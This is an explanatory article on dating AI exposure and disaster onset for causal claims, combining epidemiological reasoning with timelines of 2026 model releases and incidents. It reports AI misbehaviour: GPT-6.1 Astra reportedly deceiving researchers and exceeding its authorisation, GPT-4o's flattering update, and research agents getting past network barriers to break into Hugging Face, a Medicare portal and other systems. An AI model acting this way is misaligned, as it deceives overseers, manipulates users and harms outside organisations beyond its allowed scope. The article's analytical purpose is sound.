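# Choosing exposure dates and time windows when testing whether an AI deployment caused a disaster

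## What is claimed when a disaster is linked to an AI deployment by its timing?

When a disaster follows soon after an organisation puts an AI system into use, people often link the two because of their timing. According to Boston 25 News' *FAA says new SMART system was not cause of nationwide ground stop*, this suspicion arose in November 2026, when US flights were stopped nationwide three days after the Federal Aviation Administration had extended an AI planning system to the whole country, though the agency denied a link. The reasoning is much older than AI. Doctors meet it whenever someone falls ill after a vaccination, and many of the methods for testing it come from epidemiology, the study of how often diseases occur in populations and why.

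### The parts of the claim

In a hypothetical case, the company that runs a regional electricity grid switches on an AI assistant on 1 March. The assistant recommends how to route power between lines, and control-room staff decide whether to follow its recommendations. On 9 March a blackout hits the region, and by that evening people are saying that the grid failed eight days after the AI was switched on.

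Anyone who wants to test that remark has to specify six things. The exposure is the contact between an AI system and the people or systems through which it could cause the harm, in this case the control-room staff who read the recommendations. The exposure date is the day from which an analysis treats that contact as having begun, here 1 March. The onset date is the day the harm began, here 9 March. The onset date is often not the date in the news, because although everyone notices a blackout at once, a theft of data can go on for months before anyone discovers it, and longer before anyone discloses it. The lag is the time from the exposure date to the onset date, here eight days.

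The time window is the range of lags within which the analyst counts a disaster as linked to the exposure. Suppose the company's engineers decided, before they switched anything on, to count any blackout from 1 to 14 March. The blackout of 9 March falls inside that window, so it counts as a match. The analyst also needs the baseline rate, which is how often such blackouts happen without the assistant.

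The eight-day lag has to be compared with the baseline rate of blackouts before it means anything. If blackouts of this size occur in the region at random, twelve times a year on average, then any fourteen-day window has a 37% chance of containing at least one, regardless of what the company switches on. At one blackout a year the chance is 3.8%, and at one every ten years it is about 0.4%. (The formula is 1 − e^(−rw), where r is the average number of blackouts per day and w is the number of days in the window.) The lag is eight days in all three cases, but the coincidence is really surprising only in the last.

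Vaccine researchers make this calculation before a campaign begins, so they know how much illness to expect by coincidence. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2013), in *The Expected Number of Background Disease Events during Mass Immunization in China*, did this for Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder. Among 10 million vaccinated people, they expected 7.71 cases within six weeks of the injection even if the vaccine caused none of them, and each of those patients could truthfully report falling ill soon after the injection.

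### Three claims that people rest on timing

People use timing to support three claims that require very different evidence: that the disaster came after the deployment, that disasters are more frequent after deployments than at other times, and that this deployment caused this disaster.

To show that the disaster came after the deployment, an investigator needs only an exposure date and an onset date, but the onset date can be wrong. In *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, Rothman and Greenland (2005) place the onset of a disease at the earliest stage of the disease process, not at the first symptoms. The onset of a disaster should be dated the same way. If the harm on the grid had been a slow corruption of billing records that an auditor found on 9 March but that began on 20 February, before the assistant was deployed, the assistant could not have started it.

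The claim that disasters are more frequent after deployments can be tested only by comparing the number of disasters after many deployments, or over a long stretch of exposed time, with the number that the baseline rate predicts. One blackout after one deployment is not enough for that comparison. In *The Environment and Disease* (1965), the English statistician Austin Bradford Hill regarded frequency as the decisive matter for preventive medicine, and asked whether the undesirable event becomes more or less frequent when the suspected feature of the environment changes. One of his examples was a group of about a thousand nickel workers and pensioners in South Wales. Between 1929 and 1938, sixteen of them died of lung cancer, where national death rates predicted about one, and eleven died of cancer of the nasal sinuses, where the rates predicted a fraction of one. Causes other than cancer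 killed 67, against an expected 72. Hill thought these figures proved a grave hazard, even though nobody had identified the substance responsible.

The baseline also has to fit the case. *Bias, Precision and Timeliness of Historical (Background) Rate Comparison Methods* examined the practice of comparing illness after vaccination with past rates of illness. Without adjustment, the method raised false alarms in up to 100% of tests in some scenarios. Adjusting for age and sex, and measuring past rates from a visit to a doctor, still left the figure at around 50%. On the invented grid, blackouts may average one a year but be three times as frequent in a stormy March. The chance of a coincidental match that month then rises from 3.8% to 11%.

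Even a real excess may have a cause other than the deployment. Rothman and Greenland give the example of Down syndrome, which is more common among later-born children because their mothers tend to be older, not because of birth order itself. Similarly, if grid companies tend to switch on assistants in the same month they replace their control hardware, blackouts caused by the replacement could cluster after switch-ons even if every assistant was harmless.

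The claim people usually care about is that the assistant caused the blackout of 9 March. Rothman and Greenland define a cause of a specific event as something that preceded it and without which the event would not have happened, or would have happened only later. Under this definition, a storm, a worn relay and a bad recommendation can all be causes of one blackout. But the definition requires a comparison with the same grid on the same day without the assistant, which nobody can observe.

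Even excellent evidence about frequency leaves partly open whether an exposure caused a particular outcome. *The Probability of Causation* (Dawid, Musio and Murtas, 2017) shows why with the example of Ann, who has a headache. In an illustrative trial, 30% of people who take aspirin recover, against 12% of those who do not. These figures are all Ann needs to decide whether to take an aspirin, but if she has taken one and her headache has gone, they don't settle whether the aspirin cured it. The 12 people in every 100 who would recover untreated might also recover with aspirin, in which case the drug caused 18 of the 30 recoveries, or 60%. Or aspirin might stop those 12 from recovering and cure 30 others, in which case it caused all 30 recoveries. The trial cannot distinguish between these possibilities, because nobody can be in both groups at once. So the probability that aspirin cured Ann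 is between 60% and 100%, and even this range assumes that she resembles the people in the trial and that her decision to take the drug gives no further information about her headache.

To judge a single case, then, investigators need more than dates and rates. *Importance of Examining Incidentality in Vaccine Safety Assessment* quotes six criteria from the World Health Organization's manual for judging whether a vaccine caused one person's illness. Timing is one, and the others include definitive proof, evidence from whole populations, biological plausibility and alternative explanations. *SARS-CoV-2-Vaccine-Related Endocrine Disorders*, a review of hormone disorders after Covid vaccination, adds that it is usually impossible to be certain about an individual case. The cause of a blackout may be easier to establish than that of an illness, because control rooms keep logs. Engineers can check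 what the assistant recommended on 9 March, whether the staff followed it, and whether the line would have failed anyway.

### Why the order of events is necessary but weak evidence

Hill listed nine features of an association to consider before concluding that one thing causes another. The fourth was temporality, the order of the two in time. He asked, "which is the cart and which the horse?", thinking of cases where the order is hard to see. If workers in some trade have a lot of tuberculosis, the trade may promote the infection, or people already prone to it or infected may choose that trade.

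Later epidemiologists treated the nine features as a checklist, but *The Bradford Hill considerations on causality* points out that Hill never intended this. He wrote that none of them was indispensable. His successors are stricter about temporality. Rothman and Greenland, who find exceptions to nearly everything else on the list, call it "inarguable" because a cause has to precede its effect. They also note that a reversed order rules out causation only in the case where it occurs. A blackout on 20 February could not have been caused by an assistant that the company switched on in March, but that is not evidence for or against the assistant having caused the blackout on 9 March.

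The order of events can therefore rule out a possible cause, but it is weak evidence that something was the cause. Everything that happened before 9 March passes the same test as the assistant, including the cold spell, the new shift rota and the maintenance that a contractor postponed in January. As a rough calculation, if a harmless switch-on was equally likely to fall before or after the blackout, and a harmful one had to fall before it, then learning that the assistant was switched on before the blackout only doubles the odds that it was to blame. In practice the timing usually provides even less evidence than this, because people start from the disaster and look back for whatever had changed, so everything they list came earlier, including the harmless changes.

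*International Consensus (ICON)*, a statement by allergy specialists on reactions to vaccines, says that reports that one thing merely followed another give no support to a causal claim, though they may be a reason to carry out a careful study. That seems about right for a blackout too, where the eight days are a good reason to read the logs.

Timing also can't establish intent, however short the lag. The blackout could have come eight days after the switch-on because the assistant worked from a wrong figure for a line's capacity, a tired operator misread a correct recommendation, an intruder used the assistant's access to the network, or a squirrel shorted a transformer. An investigator who suspects that someone meant to cause the blackout, or that the assistant was pursuing a goal its operators had not set, needs evidence about instructions, messages and actions.

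### Null hypotheses, p-values and false positives

A statistical test of a timing claim starts from the null hypothesis, which assumes that the exposure makes no difference. In the example, this means that blackouts are exactly as frequent with the assistant as without it. The test starts there because, as Rothman and Greenland explain, causal hypotheses are often too vague to test directly. "The assistant causes blackouts" does not predict any particular number of them, but the null hypothesis does when combined with a baseline rate.

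The p-value measures how well the observations fit that prediction. It is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one, if the null hypothesis and every other assumption behind the calculation were true. On the grid with one blackout a year, the observed result is one blackout in the fourteen-day window, so the p-value is the chance of one or more, which we calculated earlier as 3.8%, or 0.038. Many researchers call a result "statistically significant" when the p-value is 0.05 or less. By that convention, the link between the assistant and the blackout is significant.

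It may still be a false positive, which is a link that appears in a test when none exists. If the owners of a hundred such grids all switched on assistants that did nothing, about four grids would have a blackout within fourteen days, and reporters would cover those four. For each of them, an analyst would correctly calculate a p-value of 0.038.

The p-value of 0.038 is calculated by assuming that chance was acting alone, so it cannot be the probability that the blackout was a coincidence. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, call that reading "completely backwards". If ten of 1,000 switch-ons are harmful and each causes a blackout inside the window, they produce ten matches, while the 990 harmless switch-ons produce about 37 more by coincidence. Nearly four in five of the "significant" links are then false, although each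 has a p-value of 0.038. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of 55 studies of how people understand these terms, found that the mistake is common even among people with advanced statistical training.

Hill thought that significance tests are a useful reminder of what chance can do, but contribute nothing else to proof. Greenland and colleagues warn that a p-value depends on every assumption behind it, including the assumption that nobody selected the analysis because of its result. In the example, the engineers chose 1 March as the date and fourteen days as the window before anything had happened. The warning matters a great deal for real disasters, because the people who choose the date and the window usually already know when the disaster struck.

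### The date and the window

The blackout itself does not determine the exposure date or the time window, so the analyst has to choose both. The company may have run the assistant in the background since 3 February, with three engineers reading its output. Counting from that day gives a lag of 34 days, which puts the blackout outside the fourteen-day window. The night shift may have received the assistant only on 8 March, and counting from then gives a lag of one day.

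An analyst can stretch the window in the same way. With thirty days instead of fourteen, the blackout of 9 March still counts as a match, but the chance of a coincidental match rises from 3.8% to 7.9% and the result is no longer significant. *The background occurrence of selected clinical conditions* shows the same growth in national estimates for Japan. Among people aged 65 and over, 8 or 9 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome would be expected by coincidence within a day of vaccination, about 60 within a week, and some 250 or more within a month. An analyst who chooses the exposure date and time window after the disaster can arrive at a match without being dishonest, by making choices that would have been different if the disaster had come on another day. Statisticians call this problem forking paths.

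## How many dates can one AI deployment have?

The assistant on the invented grid had three possible exposure dates, and a large language model sold to the public usually has more. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to new customers or in new products on at least five separate days in September 2026, and its staff had started using the model before the first of those days, so "the release of Astra" does not identify a single date.

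### From the end of training to withdrawal

The table lists the dates in roughly chronological order. Few models have all of them, and a leak or an update can come at almost any point. A system card is a developer's report on how it tested a model and which safeguards it added. A changelog is a dated list of changes to a product.

| Event | Who gains access | What they can do | Record that fixes the date |
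|---|---|---|---|
| End of training | Nobody new; the training team already has the model | Run tests on a finished version | The company's training logs |
| First internal deployment | The developer's employees | Use the model for real work, including on the company's own code and computers | Company logs; sometimes the system card |
| Access for outside testers | Specialist firms, government bodies | Look for dangerous abilities, sometimes with safeguards off | Test agreements; the system card, often without a day |
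| Announcement | Nobody | Read about the model and prepare for it | The developer's post, press reports |
| Limited release | Customers whom the developer picks | Real work, within agreed limits | The announcement; the customers' own logs |
| General availability | Any subscriber to a given product in a given country | Whatever that product and plan allow | Changelogs, notices from cloud providers |
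| Open publication of weights | Anyone with suitable hardware | Run, alter and pass on the model, and strip out its safeguards | The upload time in a public repository |
| Weight leak | Whoever finds or receives a copy | The same, without permission | The first public posting; for a secret theft, at best a security log |
| Silent update | Existing users | Use a model that behaves differently under its old name | The company's deployment log |
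| Suspension | Nobody; users lose access for a time | Nothing until access returns | Company notice, status page |
| Withdrawal | Nobody; users lose access for good | Nothing, unless they hold a copy of the weights | Retirement notice |

Training may have no clear end date to use as a starting point. Developers save versions of a model at various points during training, and their staff may use an early version while training continues. Developers also keep training successors. For example, OpenAI restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra on 28 August 2026, six days before it released the first version.

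A "generally available" model may not reach all users on the same day, and different users may get different versions. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), the company began rolling out GPT-6 in ordinary chat to most of its paying users on 7 October 2026 and planned to include the Free and Go plans from the next day. The first group's model was GPT-6 Sol, and the second group's was GPT-6 Luna. Anyone dating the arrival of GPT-6 in ChatGPT therefore has to choose between two days and two models.

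A changelog also tends to record the day a rollout starts rather than the day a particular person got the model. GPT-6.1 Sol went first to Pro subscribers on 29 September, with other plans to follow, and owners of enterprise workspaces could decide whether to enable it. If a hospital's administrator enabled it on 20 October, that is the hospital's exposure date, and probably only the hospital and OpenAI have a record of it.

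A model's uses can change while the model stays the same. On 25 August OpenAI announced that ChatGPT's browser agent could complete tasks on some websites that require a login. On 14 September it changed the default permission for new connections to health data, so that ChatGPT could use the data when relevant without asking each time. Both changes let existing models do more with people's accounts and records, so an analyst who looks only at model releases would miss them.

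### Claude Mythos Preview: 42 days inside the company

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is a useful case because the company published the date its staff got the model. The *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview explains that early training results suggested a very capable model, and that the company worried it might damage internal computer systems. So, for the first time, Anthropic held a 24-hour alignment review, a check for unwanted behaviour, before letting employees use an early version widely.

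| Date (2026) | Event | Days since first internal deployment |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic makes an early version available to its staff | 0 |
| No day given | Outside groups, including government organisations, test the model | – |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces the model and offers it to selected partners | 42 |
| 9 June | Anthropic publishes the system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | 105 |

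The partners maintain important software, and their terms of use limited them to using Mythos Preview for cybersecurity. Anthropic did not make the model generally available, largely because it could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers without human help. The model therefore has no public release date.

The 42 days between the first internal deployment and the announcement make a large difference to a timing claim. If an intruder broke into a hospital network on 10 April, the break-in would have come three days after the announcement but 45 days after the first internal deployment.

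The two dates also refer to different versions of the model. Employees started with an early version in February, while the evaluations in the card used the final one unless Anthropic notes otherwise. The company describes a few problematic actions by early internal versions. If an investigator uses 24 February as the exposure date, the card's test results may not describe how the model in use that day behaved.

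The date of outside testing is harder to establish. Anthropic names the subjects the testers examined, including cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical and biological weapons, but not the date they received the model. They must have had it before the company used their results in the 7 April card. An analyst can work with a range like that, provided they also report the lag as a range instead of choosing whichever end fits better.

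The next model had two names from the start, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Their system card describes them as two configurations of one new model (Anthropic, 2026). *Behold Mythos!*, an article on the release, reports that the two are identical except that Fable 5, the version for general use, restricts what users can do in areas such as security, biology and chemistry. A study of disasters that involve hacking would therefore be wrong to treat Fable 5's release as the day the public gained the abilities of Mythos 5. A suspension later cut off access to Fable 5, so a study of that model also needs an end date for the first period of exposure.

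The documents that give these dates are sometimes revised after publication. Anthropic corrected the Mythos Preview card one day after publishing it, and the changes included removing a quotation that had come from an older model. On 25 June it corrected the executive summary of the later card, changing the alignment risk from "low" to "very low". These corrections did not change the timelines, but they are a good reason to keep a dated copy of each source.

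### GPT-6 Astra: a warning, then a release in steps

OpenAI's first public date for Astra is 7 August 2026, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that the model had reached the "Critical" level in its safety rules. The company had reached this conclusion the night before. A model is at that level if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and build working attacks on them without human help.

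In the same post, OpenAI announced a pause on internal activities with Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements. Internal contact with the model had therefore begun before 7 August, and some of it stopped around that day. An analyst who used the warning's date as the exposure date would start the exposure window when contact was shrinking.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the internal deployment in stages. Astra-based models had to pass alignment tests before internal use, then went through a period of restricted deployment before more employees could use them as coding agents. The card gives no day for any of these stages, so the date in the first row of Astra's timeline has to be left blank.

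| Date (2026) | Event | Days since the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Before 7 August | Internal use begins | – |
| 7 August | OpenAI warns that Astra may be at the Critical level | 0 |
| 1 September | OpenAI confirms the level and promises a release soon | 25 |
| 3 September | A limited set of organisations gets access | 27 |
| 4 September | Business and Pro subscribers get access, then Plus subscribers | 28 |
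| 8 September | Amazon offers Astra to its cloud customers | 32 |
| 9 September | ChatGPT's voice mode can use Astra | 33 |
| 29 September | OpenAI launches always-on agents that run on Astra | 53 |

OpenAI's statement of 1 September, *Path to Astra* (2026), gave nobody access either. In it, the company explained that it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks to strengthen its protections. The release date was therefore partly a result of the safety work. This matters for any comparison of disasters before and after release, because a model held back until it has stronger safeguards reaches customers at the same time as those safeguards.

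The first customers to get GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September, were organisations in a programme called Daybreak Access, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that the limit was meant to let businesses deal with vulnerabilities first. OpenAI's release notes for that day state that Astra was not yet generally available.

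The release notes have no entry for the next day, when many more people got access, so an analyst needs press coverage to date that step. An updated story on 9to5Mac's *GPT-6* page reports that Business and Pro customers got Astra a day after the launch, and that Plus subscribers, who pay $20 a month, got it a few hours later.

According to Notebookcheck, Plus subscribers on 4 September could use Astra in Work, an agent for longer jobs, and in Codex, a programming tool, but their ordinary chat window still offered GPT-5.6 Sol as its best model. A Plus subscriber who used only the chat window had no contact with Astra that day.

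AWS's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra is now generally available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) gives 8 September as the date of general availability. That is the date for Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, but Astra was available in ChatGPT four days earlier. A larger change in what Astra could do came on 29 September, when OpenAI launched agents called dots, which each have their own cloud computer and keep working between conversations. Pro subscribers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom did not get dots at launch, so a study of harm from them would need separate exposure dates for London and New York.

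### GPT-6.1 Astra: exposure without a release

OpenAI also built a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, that it never released. According to Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (2026), which relays a Wall Street Journal report, the company had planned to launch it in October but dropped the plan because of safety concerns from internal testing. The model had reportedly failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks.

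OpenAI described the problem more mildly. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that the model was not as good as the company wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" and at telling users what work it had done. In both accounts, the model exceeded its limits. The claim of deception comes from the press account, so it deserves somewhat less weight.

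A list of AI deployments built from release dates will leave out GPT-6.1 Astra, which has no announcement of availability, first customer or changelog entry. The model still had contact with OpenAI's staff and with whatever systems it could reach in testing. If it had caused some harm in September, the list would show no matching exposure, and an analyst might count the harm as part of the baseline rate or link it to GPT-6 Astra, which had come out a few weeks before.

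The version number adds to the confusion because OpenAI released other GPT-6.1 models to the public: GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September and GPT-6.1 Terra starting on 26 October. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reports that Terra, a much cheaper model that operates desktop software, has the same Critical rating as GPT-6 Astra. A search for the release date of "GPT-6.1" produces at least two dates, neither of which is for the model that OpenAI held back.

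GPT-6.2 Astra, the next version to reach customers, was released on 17 November, 75 days after the first. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes it as available in ChatGPT Work, Codex and the company's service for developers. A chart of Astra releases would show nothing between 3 September and 17 November, although OpenAI was using at least one other version internally during part of that time.

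### When the weights leave the company

While a model runs only on its developer's computers, the developer can log who uses it and can switch it off. Once other people hold the weights, the developer can do neither, so the exposure no longer has a reliable end date and the number of people exposed can only be guessed.

OpenAI released GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text for its time, in stages during 2019 because it feared that people would use it to produce misleading news or spam. On 14 February it described the full model but published only the smallest of four versions. Larger ones followed in May and August, and the full version came out on 5 November, 264 days after the announcement. In late August, two computer scientists from Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had already published their own reconstruction of the full model. Someone studying the effects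 of GPT-2 in particular would use OpenAI's dates, but someone studying machine-written spam would also have to include the reconstruction.

Meta lost control of its release schedule much sooner. On 24 February 2023 it announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. Seven days later, on 3 March, someone posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan. On 10 March the programmer Georgi Gerganov published software that could run the smallest version on an ordinary laptop, so far more people had "suitable hardware" than on the day of the leak.

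The date of a public posting is only the latest possible date for the leak. Whoever posted LLaMA may have passed the files on privately before 3 March. In January 2024 an unknown user uploaded a language model called Miqu to a public repository. Some days later Arthur Mensch, the head of the French company Mistral, confirmed that an employee of one of Mistral's early customers had leaked it. A thief who wants the weights for personal use has no reason to post them, so the exposure date may exist only in a security log, if the company noticed the theft.

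### New behaviour under an old name

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update that changed how GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, behaved, but kept the model's name. The update reached all users the next day. People soon noticed that the model flattered them and agreed with almost anything. OpenAI later acknowledged that the model had also encouraged anger and impulsive actions. It traced the problem to a combination of changes, including a training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

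Late on 27 April the company changed the model's standing instructions as a first fix. On 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. The behaviour lasted roughly five days.

GPT-4o had been in ChatGPT since 13 May 2024, 346 days before the update. If someone came to harm on 26 April 2025 after the model had encouraged a reckless plan, an analyst who used the model's release date would get a lag of almost a year and probably dismiss the connection. An analyst who used the update's date would get a lag of two days, but could know that date only because the change was obvious enough for users to complain and for OpenAI to publish an account of it. By that account, the company had made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness since its launch, and most users could not have dated them.

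Changelogs now record some of these changes. On 16 October 2026, for instance, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Pro could run several agents on one task at the same time, without changing the model's name. But changelog entries describe what the company meant to change, so they can miss unintended effects. OpenAI also thought the GPT-4o update was an improvement when it released it.

### How companies time what outsiders can see

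Most of the dates in these timelines are public because a company decided to publish them. Buhai (2025) models that decision mathematically in *Real Option AI*. He starts from a pattern he sees among AI companies, in which long quiet periods alternate with bursts of small changes and an occasional major new model.

In Buhai's model, only the company knows the true state of its product and reputation, and that state drifts up and down at random. When it falls to a lower threshold, the company makes a cheap, easily reversed patch. When it rises to an upper threshold, the company makes what Buhai calls a pivot, a costly change such as a new underlying model. Outsiders learn of either change only from later publications about performance and safety, and the company controls how often those appear.

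Under these assumptions, the company does best to stop publishing for a short time before a major change and then publish a burst of information with it. If real companies behave this way, public records will be thinnest in the weeks when employees and testers already have the next model, so analysts who rely on those records will tend to date exposure too late.

This is a prediction from theory, and Buhai proposes ways to test it against companies' release notes and similar documents. Astra fits it poorly, because OpenAI warned about the model 27 days before the release and published detailed results on its hacking abilities two days before. One release can't establish whether the prediction is generally right, especially one that followed a serious security incident at the company, but it shows that companies aren't always silent in the weeks before a launch.

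### What the law counts as deployment

Legislators have had to define deployment too, because many of a developer's duties depend on it. Under California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, a developer deploys a frontier model (one of the general-purpose models trained with the most computing power) when it makes the model available to a third party to use, modify, copy or combine with other software. Access mainly for developing or evaluating the model does not count, and neither does use by the developer's own staff. Large developers must still explain how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, and regularly send summaries of their assessments of those risks to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

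New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, had a wider definition. Deploying a frontier model meant using it or making it available to others, with exceptions for work such as developing and evaluating models. Under that definition, a developer that gave its accountants a new model would have deployed it that day. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the basis of amendments that brought it much closer to California's law. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the amended text is the one to use for its definition.

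The European Union's AI Act uses two terms where the American laws use one. A company places an AI system or a general-purpose model on the market when it first supplies the system or model for distribution or use in the EU as part of a commercial activity, whether or not it charges. It puts a system into service when it supplies the system to a user for first use, or starts using it itself for the intended purpose. A bank that builds a system and uses it to screen its own job applicants has therefore put it into service without selling it.

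Mythos Preview and Astra are general-purpose models. Under the preamble to the European act, a developer's internal use of its own general-purpose model can count as placing it on the market if that use is essential to a product or service for others or affects people's rights. Other purely internal use does not count. The act does not cover research, testing and development before a model reaches the market.

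For Mythos Preview, California's definition gives 7 April 2026, when partners could start using the model for their own security work. New York's original wording might have given 24 February, if Anthropic's staff used the model for anything beyond developing and evaluating it. The European date depends on when the first organisation in the EU received access, which could be later than both. Legislators wrote these definitions to set when a company owes certain duties, but a model with access to a company's network can do damage before any of those duties begin.

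## Which date should count as the exposure?

The right exposure date for a particular disaster depends on how the AI system could have caused the harm, so an analyst cannot choose it from the release timeline and legal dates alone. The exposure begins when the proposed route to the harm first opens. A route is the chain of contacts leading from the system to the damage, and it opens as soon as harm could pass along it, even if none does.

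In the invented grid example, the hypothesis is that the assistant's recommendations caused the blackout by influencing the staff who decide how to move power. If the three engineers who read the output in February had no authority to act on it, the output could not yet affect the grid in this way. It could influence the day shift's decisions from 1 March and the night shift's from 8 March, so the analyst has to find out which shift's decision started the blackout to choose between those dates.

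The exposure date should be the first day on which the deployment could have caused the harm by the route being tested. An earlier date adds days when the harm could not have come by that route, and coincidental harms on those days dilute a real effect. A later date drops days when the harm could have come by that route and, worse, counts them as unexposed. For the same reasons, vaccine researchers count from the injection rather than from the day a regulator approved the vaccine.

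### Five routes and their dates

If the claim is that a model did the damage itself from inside its developer's computers, the exposure begins when the developer first uses the model with tools, meaning the ability to run code, change files or send requests to other machines. Without tools, a model only produces text, and a person would have to act on it. Developers also give models tools during training and testing, so the exposure can begin before employees get the model for their own work. For Claude Mythos Preview, this exposure therefore began no later than 24 February 2026.

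For misuse by customers, the exposure date should instead be the day those customers got access. A fraudster with a Plus subscription could misuse GPT-6 Astra from 4 September 2026, and one using Amazon's cloud could do so from 8 September. If the fraud depended on an agent that keeps running between conversations, the date is 29 September, when OpenAI launched its dots. If the culprit is unknown, the analyst should use the access date of the earliest group that could have been responsible.

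For misuse of copied weights, the exposure begins when the first copy leaves the developer's control, whether or not it was stolen. Meta offered LLaMA to approved researchers, so a copy may have left the company up to a week before a link to the weights appeared on 4chan.

People and markets can also react to news about a model they have never used, even one that never reaches a customer, such as GPT-6.1 Astra. In these cases, the exposure date is the date of the announcement or the first press report, whichever came first. The reaction may come later. Nvidia's shares fell by about 17% on 27 January 2025, a week after the Chinese company DeepSeek published its R1 model, because many investors noticed the model only when it became popular.

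For a system embedded in infrastructure, exposure begins when someone activates it at the affected site. If a water company has installed pump-control software at ten of its forty stations, a failure at an eleventh cannot count against the software unless the stations affect one another. The affected site is where the failure started, which may be far from the people it harmed. The blackout that hit New York on 14 August 2003 began with power line failures in Ohio, so an analyst testing whether new software caused it would have needed the activation date in Ohio.

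### Onset, discovery and disclosure

In 2026, AI models broke into outside systems several times while developers were training or testing the models. In each case, the harm began well before the public heard of it.

| Case | Which model acted, and was it public? | Onset | Discovery | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | Mainly an OpenAI research model that was never public; GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, also took part | 11 July (ended 13 July) | By Hugging Face that week; OpenAI linked it to its own models on 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |
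| Access to an Australian Medicare portal | An internal OpenAI research model, not public | 18 June | By OpenAI, no later than 12 August | 10 September to the agency, 24 September to the public |
| Breaches during Anthropic's evaluations | Claude Opus 4.7, a commercial model; Mythos 5, with restricted access; an internal test model, not public | From April, no exact days | 24 July | 27 July to the organisations, 30 July to the public |

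Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack on Hugging Face mainly to a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. People could easily have misidentified the model, because in July OpenAI had described it as a "pre-release" model, as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported. OpenAI later said that GPT-6 Astra, the obvious candidate by August, was not involved, according to Dubach's personal blog post *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

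The day the model first had tools is a better exposure date than the day agents gained access to the internet. A rough estimate for it is 12 May, 60 days before the attack. OpenAI was training several research models in May and June, and an agent in one of those training runs was already using tools on that date. Agents first gained unintended internet access on 26 May, 46 days before the attack. After repairs in early July, they regained outside access on 8 July, only three days before the attack, so an analyst who wanted a short lag would pick that date. But agents turned out to be able to get past the barriers, so harm was possible from the time the model had tools. The developer also knows in advance when it will give a model tools, whereas nobody could have predicted when a barrier would fail.

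The onset date depends on what counts as the harm, so here too researchers have to define the harm before choosing the date. According to Dubach, Hugging Face dates the campaign's first recovered action to 9 July, when the agents were active on another company's system, and the entry into its own production systems to 11 July. Someone studying break-ins at Hugging Face should use 11 July, while someone studying break-ins anywhere should use 9 July or an earlier date.

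Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the intrusion, but the company did not know whose system it was. OpenAI's security staff received an alert on 19 July, connected it to the intrusion on 20 July and announced the connection on 21 July. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports a five-day gap between the two companies' announcements. During that time, outsiders knew about the disaster but did not know which AI deployment to examine as the exposure.

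It is harder to say when OpenAI discovered the problem. One of its teams had noticed unauthorised internet access in late May, but the people who led the response to a security incident on 5 July did not know how much the agents were communicating. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several such signs. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated independently but looked mainly at 7 to 13 July and did not establish when OpenAI became aware. Discovery is often the vaguest of the three dates because one part of a large organisation can know something that another part does not.

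In the Medicare case, the date of onset depends on the time zone. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, puts the OpenAI agent's access to the Medicare portal at about 4 or 5 am on 19 June, Australian time. In California it was still 18 June, the date Prime Minister Anthony Albanese gave. A one-day difference hardly matters for a month-long window, but it can decide whether an event falls inside a window of a day or two.

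OpenAI came across the access while reviewing old records after the Hugging Face attack. On 10 September, Australian time, 83 days after the onset, it emailed the agency that runs Medicare. The agency's staff first saw the email the next day and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September, according to Information Age. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's own systems had not detected anything.

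The break-in by an OpenAI agent happened 77 days before GPT-6 Astra reached its first customers on 3 September, so Astra's release cannot have caused it. But the Australian agency learned of the break-in seven days after the release, so an analyst who had only the headline dates and used a fourteen-day window could link the two. The analyst would have wrongly used the release date for the exposure and the notification date for the onset.

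Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers breaches at three organisations. The company began reviewing its records on 23 July because of OpenAI's announcement. Two had noticed nothing before Anthropic told them, and Anthropic had not yet reached the third. Without the attack on Hugging Face, these breaches might still be missing from any list of incidents, and an analyst would count those months as quiet. EconoTimes has since reported that Anthropic has disclosed four cases.

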